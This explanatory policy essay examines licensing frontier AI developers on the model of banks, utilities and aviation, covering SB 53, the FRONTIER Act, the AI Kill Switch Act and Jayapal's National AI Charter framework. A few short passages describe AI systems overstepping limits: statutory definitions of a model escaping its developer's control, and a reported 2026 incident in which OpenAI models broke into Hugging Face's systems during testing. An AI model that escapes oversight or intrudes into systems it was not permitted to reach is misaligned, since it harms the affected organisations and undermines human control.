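# Licensing Frontier AI Developers on the Model of Banks and Utilities

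## What a licence is and the two routes to restraint

A licence for frontier AI developers would be a government permission that a company must hold before building or selling the most capable AI systems. Banks and power generators already work under such permissions. The permission carries duties that last as long as the business does, and the authority that grants it can take it away. Some proposals would extend this arrangement to AI. *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (Office of Congresswoman Pramila Jayapal, 2026), for example, proposes a federal charter.

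The aim is restraint, which means longer testing, later release, and sometimes no release at all when a system could hurt people. A legislature can seek this by binding every competitor to the same rule, or by changing what a company's directors have to pursue.

### Frontier developers and the people their mistakes reach

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can draft contracts, write software and answer chemistry questions. Each law or bill sets its own numerical threshold. Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (Senate Bill 53, or SB 53), enacted in September 2025, a frontier model is one trained using more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. A frontier developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had more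 than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Few companies are that large. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI among the firms that would meet the same revenue threshold in a draft federal bill.

A frontier developer's mistakes can harm people who never used its product, whereas a badly run restaurant mostly harms its own customers. SB 53 defines the danger in terms of harm to those outsiders. In AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an online copy of the statute, "catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that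 the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from its developer's or user's control.

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) explain in *Frontier AI Regulation* why a developer cannot simply contain such harm. A model can turn out to have abilities nobody expected or tested for, and users keep finding ways round the safeguards. Models also spread. When Meta let researchers apply for access to its LLaMa model in February 2023, users posted the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, on several websites within a week.

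A model does not need exotic abilities to cause large-scale harm. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, describe a system that hundreds of millions of people, businesses and agencies rely on, where one successful attack makes programs across the economy malfunction at once. The developer collects the revenue from an early release while other people bear part of the risk, so a company that weighs only its own gains and losses will take more risk than they would accept.

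### Licence, liability, disclosure and standard

Driving illustrates each of the main legal tools. Liability applies only after damage is done, as when a driver has to pay for demolishing a neighbour's wall. A disclosure duty requires a new car's label to state its fuel consumption and leaves buyers to draw their own conclusions. A rule that every new car must have seat belts is a product standard. A driving licence differs from all three because it starts from a prohibition. Nobody may drive on a public road without one, the holder has to keep to its conditions, and the state can withdraw it.

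American federal law defines a licence broadly. The National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act* includes permits, certificates, approvals, registrations and charters. In the narrower sense used here, a licence is a government permission without which an activity is unlawful, and a licence condition is a continuing duty that the holder must meet to keep the licence. A charter is a licence that also creates the company or defines its powers. Under the federal banking statute, in PolicyRisk's *Title 12, §24*, for example, a national bank comes into existence as "a body corporate" once its founders make and file its articles and organization certificate.

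Lawyers call such a requirement a prior restraint, because it stops people before they have done anything wrong. CPIL's *A Theory of Regulation* justifies prior restraint by the need to prevent irreparable harm. A lawsuit cannot undo a botched operation, so the state keeps unfit surgeons out and removes those whose work falls below the minimum. The paper also describes California's New Motor Vehicle Board, which can hear a car dealer's protest against a competitor's plan to open nearby, and which rejected Paul Rusnak's plan. A power meant to keep out dangerous operators can therefore also keep out unwelcome competitors, and established companies have good reason to ask regulators to use it that way.

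Governments could rely on liability instead of licensing. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, argues that the choice between liability and regulation depends on four factors: whether the company or the authority knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would actually sue it, and what the system costs to run. For frontier AI, knowledge and running costs favour liability, because developers know far more about their models than any agency does and courts act only after something has gone wrong. The other two factors favour rules set in advance, because the damage from a catastrophe could exceed everything the company owns, and a victim may never be able to trace an attack to the model the attacker used.

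In a 1983 working paper of the same title, Shavell concluded that activities posing major hazards to health or the environment should be directly regulated. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1984) found that combining regulation with liability is generally best, because regulators have incomplete information and parties that cause harm may escape paying for it. A licence would therefore supplement liability rather than replace it.

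SB 53 is an example of a disclosure duty. A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, publish a report with each new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. In an analysis of an earlier version, the California Assembly observed that the bill set no particular standards for safety plans and required developers only to explain whether and how they managed the risk. The enacted statute goes further by requiring a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes, but the developer writes that framework itself and doesn't need anyone's permission to release a model.

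A product standard with penalties would go further, but Anderljung and colleagues point out that penalties are imposed after the violation. They propose licensing to prevent violations, and only for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches look inadequate. In 2023 they thought that licensing the models that existed then might be too burdensome for the danger they posed.

### A company, an activity or a product

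George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center sorts regulation into 36 forms and lists permits separately from pre-market approval. The distinction matters because a state can attach its permission to a company, as banking law does, or to a product or an activity. Drug law attaches it to the product, so a manufacturer may sell a particular medicine only after proper testing. American rules on dangerous pathogens attach it to an activity. Most people who possess, use or transfer certain germs and toxins must register with the government and accept inspections, even if they never sell anything.

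For AI, a product licence would mean approval of each model before release, and an activity licence would mean permission to start a very large training run. A company licence would cover the developer as a whole, including its security, its staff and how it uses its models internally.

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue for aiming regulation at the company, though they take no position on whether it should need a licence. Once a manufacturer has shipped a batch of medicine, little it does afterwards can make those pills more dangerous, whereas a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe financial product risky overnight. They think AI is more like banking in this respect. If a developer fails to vet a new employee who then sabotages its safety systems, no test of the model would have revealed the problem. Product approval can still be useful, because a company with excellent procedures may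 be about to release a dangerous model, and approval requires an official decision before it does. Anderljung and colleagues would consider requiring permission for both development and deployment, partly because someone can steal a model before its release.

### What directors owe, and to whom

The licence holder is a company, and the people at the top who decide what it does are its directors. They act under a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty of care and loyalty ordinarily owed to the company and its shareholders. Care means making decisions attentively, and loyalty means not using the company for one's own ends. Hamermesh and Strine (2017) date the first Delaware decision to say that directors have a fiduciary relationship with the corporation and its stockholders to 1888. Delaware's decisions carry unusual weight because most large American companies incorporate there. A stranger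 injured by the company's product may have a claim against the company, but the directors ordinarily owe that stranger no fiduciary duty.

Shareholder primacy is the view, or on some readings the rule, that directors should run the company for its shareholders' benefit. Elhauge (2005), in *Sacrificing Corporate Profits in the Public Interest*, reconstructs the case for it. Its defenders accept that other things matter, but argue that a single goal is easier to monitor than several and that directors should not make shareholders pay for causes the shareholders did not choose. If an activity harms outsiders, a separate law should prohibit or tax it for everyone, and directors should maximise profit within that law. Elhauge rejects this account. He notes that no American state has a statute requiring directors to maximise profit, that every state allows companies to make unprofitable donations,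 and that thirty states, not including Delaware, responded to the takeovers of the 1980s by allowing or requiring directors to consider employees, communities and other groups.

The dispute matters less in practice than one might expect, because under the business judgment rule courts decline to second-guess directors' honest business decisions. *The Duty of Care and the Business Judgment Rule* recounts how a shareholder named Shlensky sued because Philip Wrigley refused to hold night baseball games at Wrigley Field. Wrigley thought of baseball as a daytime sport and worried about the neighbourhood. The directors argued that courts do not interfere with honest business judgments unless someone shows fraud, illegality or a conflict of interest, and Shlensky lost. Hamermesh and Strine justify such deference on the grounds that higher rewards tend to come with higher risks, and that legal training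 may not equip a judge to say whether a decision that turned out badly was careless.

So the directors of a frontier developer can probably delay a model for six months of extra testing without fear of a shareholder lawsuit, as long as they honestly believe that a disaster would be bad for business. Elhauge goes further and argues that the rule inevitably protects some decisions that do sacrifice profit, because courts cannot reliably identify them. Bainbridge (2023), whose earlier work Elhauge cites for the opposing view, devotes part of an article to whether the rule makes the debate over corporate purpose moot.

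The same rule protects directors who skip the six months of testing, provided they break no law and have no conflict of interest. It lets directors be careful but gives nobody outside the company a way to require it.

### The common rule and the company's purpose

A uniform mandate is a legal rule that binds all competitors, so none loses business to a rival by obeying it. Suppose two developers have similar models almost ready, and each could make its own safer with three more months of work. If only one waits, its customers may switch to the other and stay there. If the law makes both wait, both bear the cost of the delay, but neither loses its place in the market. A numerical model of two competing developers can quantify this effect. California's SB 53 applies the idea to reporting. The legislature found that the major developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily but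 that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently, so it made reporting compulsory. A mandate also clarifies directors' duties. Even the strictest version of shareholder primacy requires them to pursue profit within the law, so a director who insists on a legally required test is no longer spending shareholders' money to satisfy her own conscience.

But a mandate can cover only conduct that the regulator can specify and observe. Ball and Ramakrishnan take the threshold of 10^26 operations as their example. California first proposed it in an earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024. Around that time OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many larger ones at mathematics and programming and almost certainly fell below the threshold. A rule that named dangerous abilities directly would be hard to apply, because such abilities tend to appear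 during training, when they are hardest to measure. It would also give developers a reason not to look for them. Elhauge sees this as a general problem with the law, which always misses some bad conduct because a rule strict enough to catch all of it would also catch good conduct.

Corporate-purpose reform works from inside the company, by changing what the company is for or whose interests its directors may or must serve. Its advantage is that directors can act on a worrying test result that no statute anticipated, months before an official hears of it. A reform that only permits directors to serve those interests largely confirms the discretion they already have under the business judgment rule, while one that requires them to do so needs somebody with the power to enforce it.

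Investors can also override a company's purpose. Elhauge imagines a timber company whose managers refuse to clear-cut a forest, although clear-cutting is legal and profitable. They can say that leaving the trees standing protects the firm's reputation and later harvests, and no court will prove them wrong. Then a firm with a record of clear-cutting offers far more than the current share price, which shows how much restraint costs. Elhauge defends laws against hostile takeovers partly because they preserve managers' freedom to refuse. Critics of the 1980s statutes suspected that managers wanted that freedom in order to keep their jobs.

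Rivals put pressure on a company even when no bidder appears. Elhauge is reassured that market forces stop managers from being too generous with other people's money. In a race between developers, the same forces hurt the careful company, which loses revenue it needs to train its next model. Changing that company's purpose does not slow the others.

Scholars have tended to study these routes separately. Elhauge suggests that this is because specialists in company law can leave harm to outsiders to others if other laws deal with it. A licence could combine the two routes. Every developer would have to hold one, so it could serve as a uniform mandate, and its conditions could apply to the board as well as the laboratory. The directors' duties might then cover some of what the written rules miss, while the common rule kept less careful competitors from undercutting a careful board. But the licence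 might instead have the weaknesses of both routes, with conditions that officials cannot check and duties that nobody enforces.

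## Who would need a licence and who would grant it

How much a licence restrains developers depends on which companies need one and who can refuse it. Politicians, executives and scholars in the United States have argued about both questions since 2023. Congress has never passed a licensing law for frontier AI, but several bills now define the companies such a law might cover.

### From the 2023 hearing to the 2026 bills

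On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that the government should create an agency to license AI work above a certain level of capability, with the power to revoke licences. Anderljung and colleagues cite the hearing and quote a similar call from Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, a research institute. They also report that support for official pre-approval of certain AI systems was 52 percent in a January 2022 poll and 70 percent in a later survey.

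Their paper distinguishes a licence to deploy a model from a licence to develop one. A deployment licence alone would not cover the period before public release, when developers use new models internally and have crowdworkers test them. It would also miss a company that chose never to release a model and instead sold what the model helped it invent. A development licence would cover these cases and let officials watch how the technology changes.

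In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published an outline framework, with no bill attached, that included licences for advanced models. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, named three stages that a government could license: setting up the chips, training the model and deploying it. In his example Microsoft would need a licence for its data centre, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to offer it to customers. A single licence could also cover the whole process. Smith warned that sprawling requirements could entrench a handful of powerful companies.

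In the 2024 paper *An FDA for AI?*, Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist known for his history of American drug regulation, and Carson Ezell examined the comparison with medicines. They studied approval regulation, in which a government permits a product only after its maker has run required experiments on it, and found that it fits AI poorly in several ways. It is hard to say where one AI product ends and the next begins, whereas a pill has a fixed composition. Nobody can reliably estimate the probability of the worst harms, and several companies may share responsibility for one system. Carpenter and Ezell recommended learning from other kinds of AI regulation and from better tests before attempting approval regulation.

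None of these proposals became law. Altman told another Senate committee in May 2025 that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a narrower bill later that year. It would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to join an evaluation programme run by the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and model weights on request, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Developers would not need the department's approval to release a model.

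The idea of official review before release returned in voluntary form in June 2026, when President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before wider release. *Free to Build* (aicentral, 2026) says that an earlier draft reportedly had 90-day windows, and that the administration shelved it after lobbying from Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg.

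Some members of Congress have gone much further. The law firm Crowell & Moring's survey *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. The bill would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. The pause resembles the ban that any licensing system starts from, but what happens afterwards depends on the powers Congress gives the agency. Jayapal's October proposal for a national AI charter, by contrast, borrows openly from banking.

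### The model or the company

A licensing law needs a test for which companies have to apply. The usual proposal is to use the amount of computing that goes into training a model, and 10^26 operations has become the standard figure. This test is attractive because a developer knows roughly how large a training run will be before starting it.

A statute would also have to specify how to count the operations, and Ball and Ramakrishnan list some of the cases it would have to settle. A developer may use one model to write training material for another, and that work might or might not count. Training runs often crash and restart from a saved copy, so part of the computing happens twice. A model that kept learning from its users would go on adding operations for as long as it was in service. A covered model might also produce a better design for its successor, which could then be trained with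 far less computing and fall below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan think lawmakers could answer these questions, but different states would answer them differently, and developers would have a reason to choose the counting method that kept them just under the threshold.

Dozens or hundreds of small models can also work together on a task. Each may fall below the threshold, but there is no good reason to assume the group is less dangerous than one large model.

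A legislature could set the threshold by the cost of the computing instead of the quantity, but falling prices would then change which training runs the law covers. Suppose a rented chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour. A run of 10^26 operations then takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $139 million. If the rent falls to $1, the same run costs about $69 million. A law with a $100 million threshold would cover the first run and miss the second, although the resulting models would be equally capable. A threshold set at a fixed number of operations has the opposite problem, because every year it covers more companies that are far from the frontier.

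Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the rules to companies rather than to individual models. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or who plans to spend that much in the current one. They count between five and ten American firms at the frontier. Such firms change more slowly than their models, and legislators without technical training can understand a budget more easily than a training method. A high threshold also exempts start-ups and lets a small agency concentrate on a few companies.

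One objection is that a developer could split its spending among subsidiaries to avoid needing a licence. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that existing law already deals with this tactic; banking regulators, for example, check whether companies are under common control. They add that, with so few firms at the frontier, an attempt to hide would be easy to notice.

They have more trouble with companies that spend little. They admit that they have no very good answer to the possibility that dangerous abilities will spread and that developers well behind the frontier could then help someone make a biological weapon. Anderljung and colleagues give an early example of how cheaply others can build on a leader's work. In March 2023 Stanford researchers spent less than $600 adapting Meta's LLaMa model in an attempt to recreate ChatGPT, though later research found that the copy fell short of the original.

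The test for who needs a licence and the licence's conditions can cover different things. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider a mixed design in which training one very large model brings the whole company under supervision. For licensing, this seems better than a spending test alone. A law could require a licence from any company that plans either a training run above the computing threshold or spending above the money threshold. Covering plans matters because a rule based only on last year's accounts cannot require a newcomer to get permission for its first dangerous model.

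### Coverage in the current bills

The three proposals in the table would impose new duties on developers that meet their tests, but would not require them to have a licence before training or releasing a model. Their thresholds are still useful because a licensing law would need similar ones.

The first is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sponsored by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The second is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), from Ted Lieu, a Democrat. The third is a private draft that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, shared with members of Congress. Anthropic published the policy framework behind that draft in June 2026, and Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) gives the framework's coverage figures.

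| Proposal | Model test | Company test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, "large" developer | More than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million **and** at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; annual outside audit |
| FRONTIER Act, "very large" developer | The same | Over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion **and** at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Also assessment by a licensed verification organisation |
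| AI Kill Switch Act | Computing worth more than $100 million at current cloud prices | At least $500 million in revenue from the technology in the previous year | Keep the ability to shut the system down; report incidents within 15 days |
| Anthropic's draft, with the June framework's figures in Baker Botts | "Very large models" | More than $500 million a year from AI **or** more than $1 billion a year spent on AI research | Test models, publish safety plans, accept outside evaluation |

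A start-up that spent $1.5 billion last year, has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and sells nothing would escape the FRONTIER Act's framework and audit duties, which apply only to companies with revenue as well as spending. The Kill Switch Act would not cover it either. Anthropic's framework would probably cover it, because spending alone is enough, and so would Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording. Requiring revenue protects young companies from paperwork, but it leaves a gap because a model can be dangerous before it earns anything.

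As introduced, the Kill Switch Act also would not cover a developer that kept a powerful model entirely for its own use, because it applies only to companies that make their technology available to others through an online service or something similar. The Department of Homeland Security, which would run the scheme, could revise these definitions by rule every year.

Officials would have less freedom under the FRONTIER Act. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review the thresholds at least every two years, taking account of more efficient training methods, but could only raise them. Greater efficiency is a reason to lower a computing threshold, because developers can produce the same abilities with fewer operations. Under the 2025 evaluation bill, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but both houses of Congress would have to approve it. A licensing law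 that left the definition to Congress in this way could fall behind the technology within a year or two, but letting officials change it freely would give them power over companies that Congress had never thought of covering.

### An agency, an industry body or private certifiers

A government agency is the obvious authority to grant licences, and Smith considered several. The Department of Commerce already controls exports of advanced chips and has experience testing models. The Department of Energy runs national laboratories with supercomputers and guards nuclear secrets that some tests would have to involve. Congress could also create a new agency. Any of these agencies would need to hire engineers from the industry, which employs most of the experts. Smith thought the ability to act quickly might matter most.

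Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in June 2026 that the government oversee AI as it oversees aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues separate certificates for an aircraft's design, the factory that builds it and the airline that flies it, so it licenses both products and companies. But the FAA also shows how hard it is for an agency to keep up with its industry. It lets some employees of manufacturers do certification work on its behalf, and congressional investigators criticised that arrangement after two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019.

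A self-regulatory organisation gives the industry an open role in regulation. The industry funds the organisation, which writes and enforces rules for its members under a government agency's oversight. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar plan in July 2026, and a Treasury proposal is also modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers.

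Most firms that buy and sell securities for the public must register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, and also join FINRA. FINRA's staff draft new rules, often after consulting member firms, and its board, which has more public than industry representatives, approves the drafts. FINRA then files each rule with the SEC, which generally publishes it for comment and decides whether to approve it. The SEC can also change FINRA's rules on its own initiative. Members, rather than taxpayers, fund the system through charges on their revenue, staff and trades. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

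This arrangement is attractive for AI because an industry body could match industry pay for engineers and revise technical rules faster than a government department could. But FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, and none supplies most of its budget or knowledge. A body for frontier AI might have fewer than ten members, each of which would know exactly how a proposed rule would affect its rivals. The agency overseeing it would need enough expertise of its own to recognise rules that protected members from competition or from the cost of being careful, which would remove much of the saving.

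The FRONTIER Act would license private certifiers rather than developers. The Under Secretary would grant licences to "independent verification organisations", which would assess very large developers. An applicant would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan explaining its tests and its staff's qualifications. A certifier would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to fall short. It would keep the licence if it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored, which gives it a reason to report problems.

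Under the act, these organisations are to judge a developer's safeguards adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Two honest certifiers could reach opposite conclusions, since one might think a disaster ten times more likely than the other does. A developer who could choose between them would prefer the more optimistic one. The separate annual audit for large developers has a similar weakness, because the developer hires the auditor and is allowed to pay it, although neither may have a financial interest in the other.

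Under Anthropic's draft, outside evaluators would register with the Department of Commerce, and a federal judge would decide whether to halt a model. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, the blogger thezvi regards this as a company protecting itself from enforcement. He also quotes Charlie Bullock, who finds the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act on rulemaking and emergency powers but thinks the reason may be that a president who disliked a particular developer could abuse those powers most easily.

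Bullock's worry applies more strongly to licences, because an official can refuse one without proving that anything has gone wrong. Moving the decision to an industry body would reduce that danger but increase the risk of favouritism among competitors. The most defensible arrangement is probably for private experts to run the tests and a public agency to make the decision, under published criteria and with a quick appeal to a court. American constitutional law broadly supports this approach.

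### Whether the law allows a licence

An American agency can require a licence only if Congress has given it the power, and the Supreme Court has become stricter about this. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) it held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before deciding questions of great economic and political importance, and in *Loper Bright* (2024) it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. The Biden administration had used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make developers report on large training runs, under an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. Using the same law to create a full licensing system would have exposed the government to a lawsuit. A new statute would avoid this problem if it specified which activity needs a licence, which agency grants it and that the agency may refuse.

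Congress can also delegate too much. The Constitution gives Congress the power to legislate, so a statute must contain an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. This test is easy to meet, and the Supreme Court has not struck down a federal law for failing it since 1935. A standard such as the FRONTIER Act's comparison of benefits and catastrophic risks would probably meet it.

Courts are more suspicious when the power goes to a private body. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a telephone subsidy scheme that a private corporation helped to run, because a federal agency kept control of the decisions. But in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the federal appeals court in Washington found that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage firm before the SEC had a chance to review the expulsion. An AI organisation modelled on FINRA could presumably write draft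 rules and inspect developers, but it would face the same objection if it shut a developer out of the business on its own authority.

The free-speech questions are less settled. Under the First Amendment, courts are especially hostile to rules that require permission before speaking, and software code may count as speech. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel treated the source code of an encryption program as expression and ruled against a requirement to get a licence before exporting it. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, which ended without a new ruling on the point. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. It rested its decision on the difference between what a program expresses and what it does.

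A licence for very large training runs fits the reasoning in *Corley* quite well, since the government would be concerned with what the finished system could do. So does a requirement to guard model weights against theft. A developer that publicly releases its weights has a better argument against the licence, because the licence would forbid publication.

It is even harder to say whether model outputs are protected speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined in May 2025 to hold, at that early stage, that a chatbot's words were protected. Other courts may disagree, and users have an interest in receiving information whether or not a machine can be said to speak. A licence condition that barred a model from giving working instructions for a nerve agent would have a strong justification, but one that restricted its political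 opinions would almost certainly fail.

In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court allowed states to review films before release only if the censor decided quickly, went to court to defend a refusal and got a prompt ruling. If the courts treated the release of a model as speech, a licensing agency could not leave an application undecided for a year. A careful legislature would write deadlines and narrow criteria into the law in case the courts took that view.

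### After the November 2026 elections

No law in force in the United States requires a licence to develop or release a frontier model. China comes closer to requiring one. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities if the service could influence public opinion. Those rules largely govern the content these services generate, and they don't require a licence to develop the most capable models.

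According to Tam's *United States*, the Trump administration has mostly preferred voluntary safeguards. The most prominent is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the president signed on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). Some licence conditions might be much the same, but the accord is not legally enforceable, and a company that ignored it would not lose permission to operate.

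States have gone further than the White House, though without requiring developers to get permission. California has a disclosure law, New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. Several federal proposals would displace such laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would override state AI laws and impose a duty of care on developers. Trahan's office says the legislation she wrote with Obernolte would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). A single federal rule would come closer to binding all competitors equally, but the public would lose protection if it were weaker than the state laws it replaced.

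LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the bill was introduced on 23 July and referred to two House committees. In September, Obernolte told a broadband industry conference that he hoped for a hearing in November and that a combined bill could be ready for a floor vote in December, Saxena reported. The Kill Switch Act was also in committee, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act*. Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

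The elections then changed the balance of power. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, counted at least 259 Democrats to 173 Republicans in the incoming House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. On 1 December they reported that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would displace only state laws less strict than the federal one. It would also add disclosure and audit duties for developers that use AI systems to help build new models with little human involvement. They describe no provision that would require a developer to obtain a licence.

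A Democratic majority cannot pass such a law alone. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to end a filibuster, a tactic the minority can use to delay a bill. Overriding a presidential veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone voted. Lau and colleagues calculate that this would require votes from 11 Republican senators and up to 31 House Republicans. Wiblin sees better prospects for incident reporting, whistleblower protection and perhaps kill switches, which already have support in both parties. He also suggests attaching AI provisions to bills that Congress has to pass. A full licensing system would be a much larger addition to a defence budget, and it does not yet have a leading bill.

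## The National AI Charter Act framework of October 2026

The closest thing to such a bill is the National AI Charter Act, which Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Seattle, proposed on 1 October 2026. It is a framework that describes what a law would contain. Some reports call it a bill, but she had not introduced one by late November. She had promised a federal charter similar to the one that applies to banks at a hearing she hosted in September, according to News India Times' *Congresswoman Jayapal Hosts Hearing On Big Tech And Surveillance AI*.

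According to the Office of Congresswoman Pramila Jayapal, national bank charters inspired the AI charter's constant oversight, safety rules and limits on what else a company may own, while its testing before release follows the rules for nuclear materials and dangerous weapons. The office also defends putting so much into one proposal on tactical grounds, arguing that when Congress treats privacy, children's safety, workers' rights and market concentration as separate issues, lobbyists can divide the people who care about them and stall each small bill in turn.

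### The $1 billion line

Every AI company would need a charter to do business in the United States. The charter would define what the company may do and own, as a bank's charter does. It would presumably not create the company, since OpenAI and its competitors already exist under state company law.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that a company worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress itself. Smaller companies would apply to a new National AI Charter Authority, which would also check that companies kept to the terms of their charters and manage the federal testing. Charters would require reapproval every ten years. A bipartisan council of state attorneys general would advise the Authority, and charter fees would fund it. The fees would protect the Authority from budget cuts by a hostile Congress,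 but it would lose income whenever it closed a company.

The dividing line depends on a company's valuation, whereas the FRONTIER Act uses computing, revenue and spending. A private company's valuation usually comes from its latest sale of shares. If investors pay $100 million for a tenth of a start-up, the company is valued at $1 billion and its founders must go to Congress. If they pay $95 million for the same tenth, it is valued at $950 million and the founders deal with the Authority instead, even though the company's models are no safer. A firm that sells note-taking software to dentists could also cross the line without training anything dangerous, so Congress might spend much of its time on companies that pose little catastrophic risk.

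### Terms for catastrophic risk

Before releasing a high-risk system, a company would have to prove its safety in an isolated government testing facility and receive federal approval. Government officials and certified nonprofits could keep testing the system after its release. The company would also have to maintain an emergency shutdown that federal safety inspectors could order directly. Under Anthropic's draft bill, by contrast, a federal judge would decide whether to halt a model.

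Approval before release would not have prevented the best-known accident of 2026, which happened during internal testing. Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026) recounts that OpenAI revealed in July that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic, Google and Meta have since disclosed other incidents. Terms that apply to the company all the time are more useful for accidents like these, including the round-the-clock oversight and a legal duty to identify and prevent systemic risks and public harm.

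Jayapal's article in The Capitol Forum, *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (2026), describes a further term that would ban companies from deploying models with catastrophic risks. These include any scenario in which AI could escape human control, help build weapons of mass destruction or "facilitate crime". Taken literally, the crime provision would ban every chatbot, because a model that can write a letter from a bank can also write a fraudulent one. California's SB 53 avoids this problem by setting thresholds for deaths, injuries and financial damage. A bill based on the framework would need similar thresholds.

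Executives would have to sign safety and compliance certifications under penalty of perjury every quarter of a ten-year charter. American executives already certify their companies' financial reports in a similar way. The threat of prosecution discourages lying, but an executive who believes a false statement does not commit perjury, so she might prefer not to hear about a worrying test result. The duty to identify risks should help, because failing to look for them would also break the terms.

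An independent chief safety officer would report to the company's board. The framework would also reserve board seats for a technical safety expert, someone from a union and a representative of the public. Jayapal writes that AI companies should serve the public interest instead of their shareholders, so she is trying to change the company's purpose as well as its rules. Whether the new directors could delay a release would depend on how many votes they had and whom the law required them to serve.

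### Terms for market power

A company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both. Jayapal argues that chip and cloud companies would otherwise control the models that depend on them. Chartered companies also could not take part in search or social media, or own businesses in sectors including retail, banking and pharmaceuticals. Google, for example, would have to separate its Gemini models from its search engine.

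To keep companies from getting round these limits, the framework would also prohibit cross-equity stakes, exclusive bundling deals and interlocking boards, where the same people sit on two companies' boards. A company that used its dominance to suppress competitors or lock in users could face an order to separate. Jayapal's similar Ending Platform Monopolies Act of 2021, which had support from both parties, would have stopped dominant online platforms from owning businesses that create conflicts of interest. The House Judiciary Committee approved it, but it never became law.

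These terms could also affect safety, but it is unclear whether they would improve it. If a developer rents its computers, the owner could cut off access in an emergency. But separating developers from computer ownership might also produce more developers at the frontier, each under pressure to release first.

### Terms for workers and consumers

Companies would have to recognise unions and bargain with them, and could not compel employees to train the systems designed to replace them. The framework would restrict the use of AI to reduce pay. Developers would have to get permission and pay to use copyrighted works, trade secrets or a person's likeness. The framework would also bar certain uses of surveillance data, such as records of people's movements, purchases and health.

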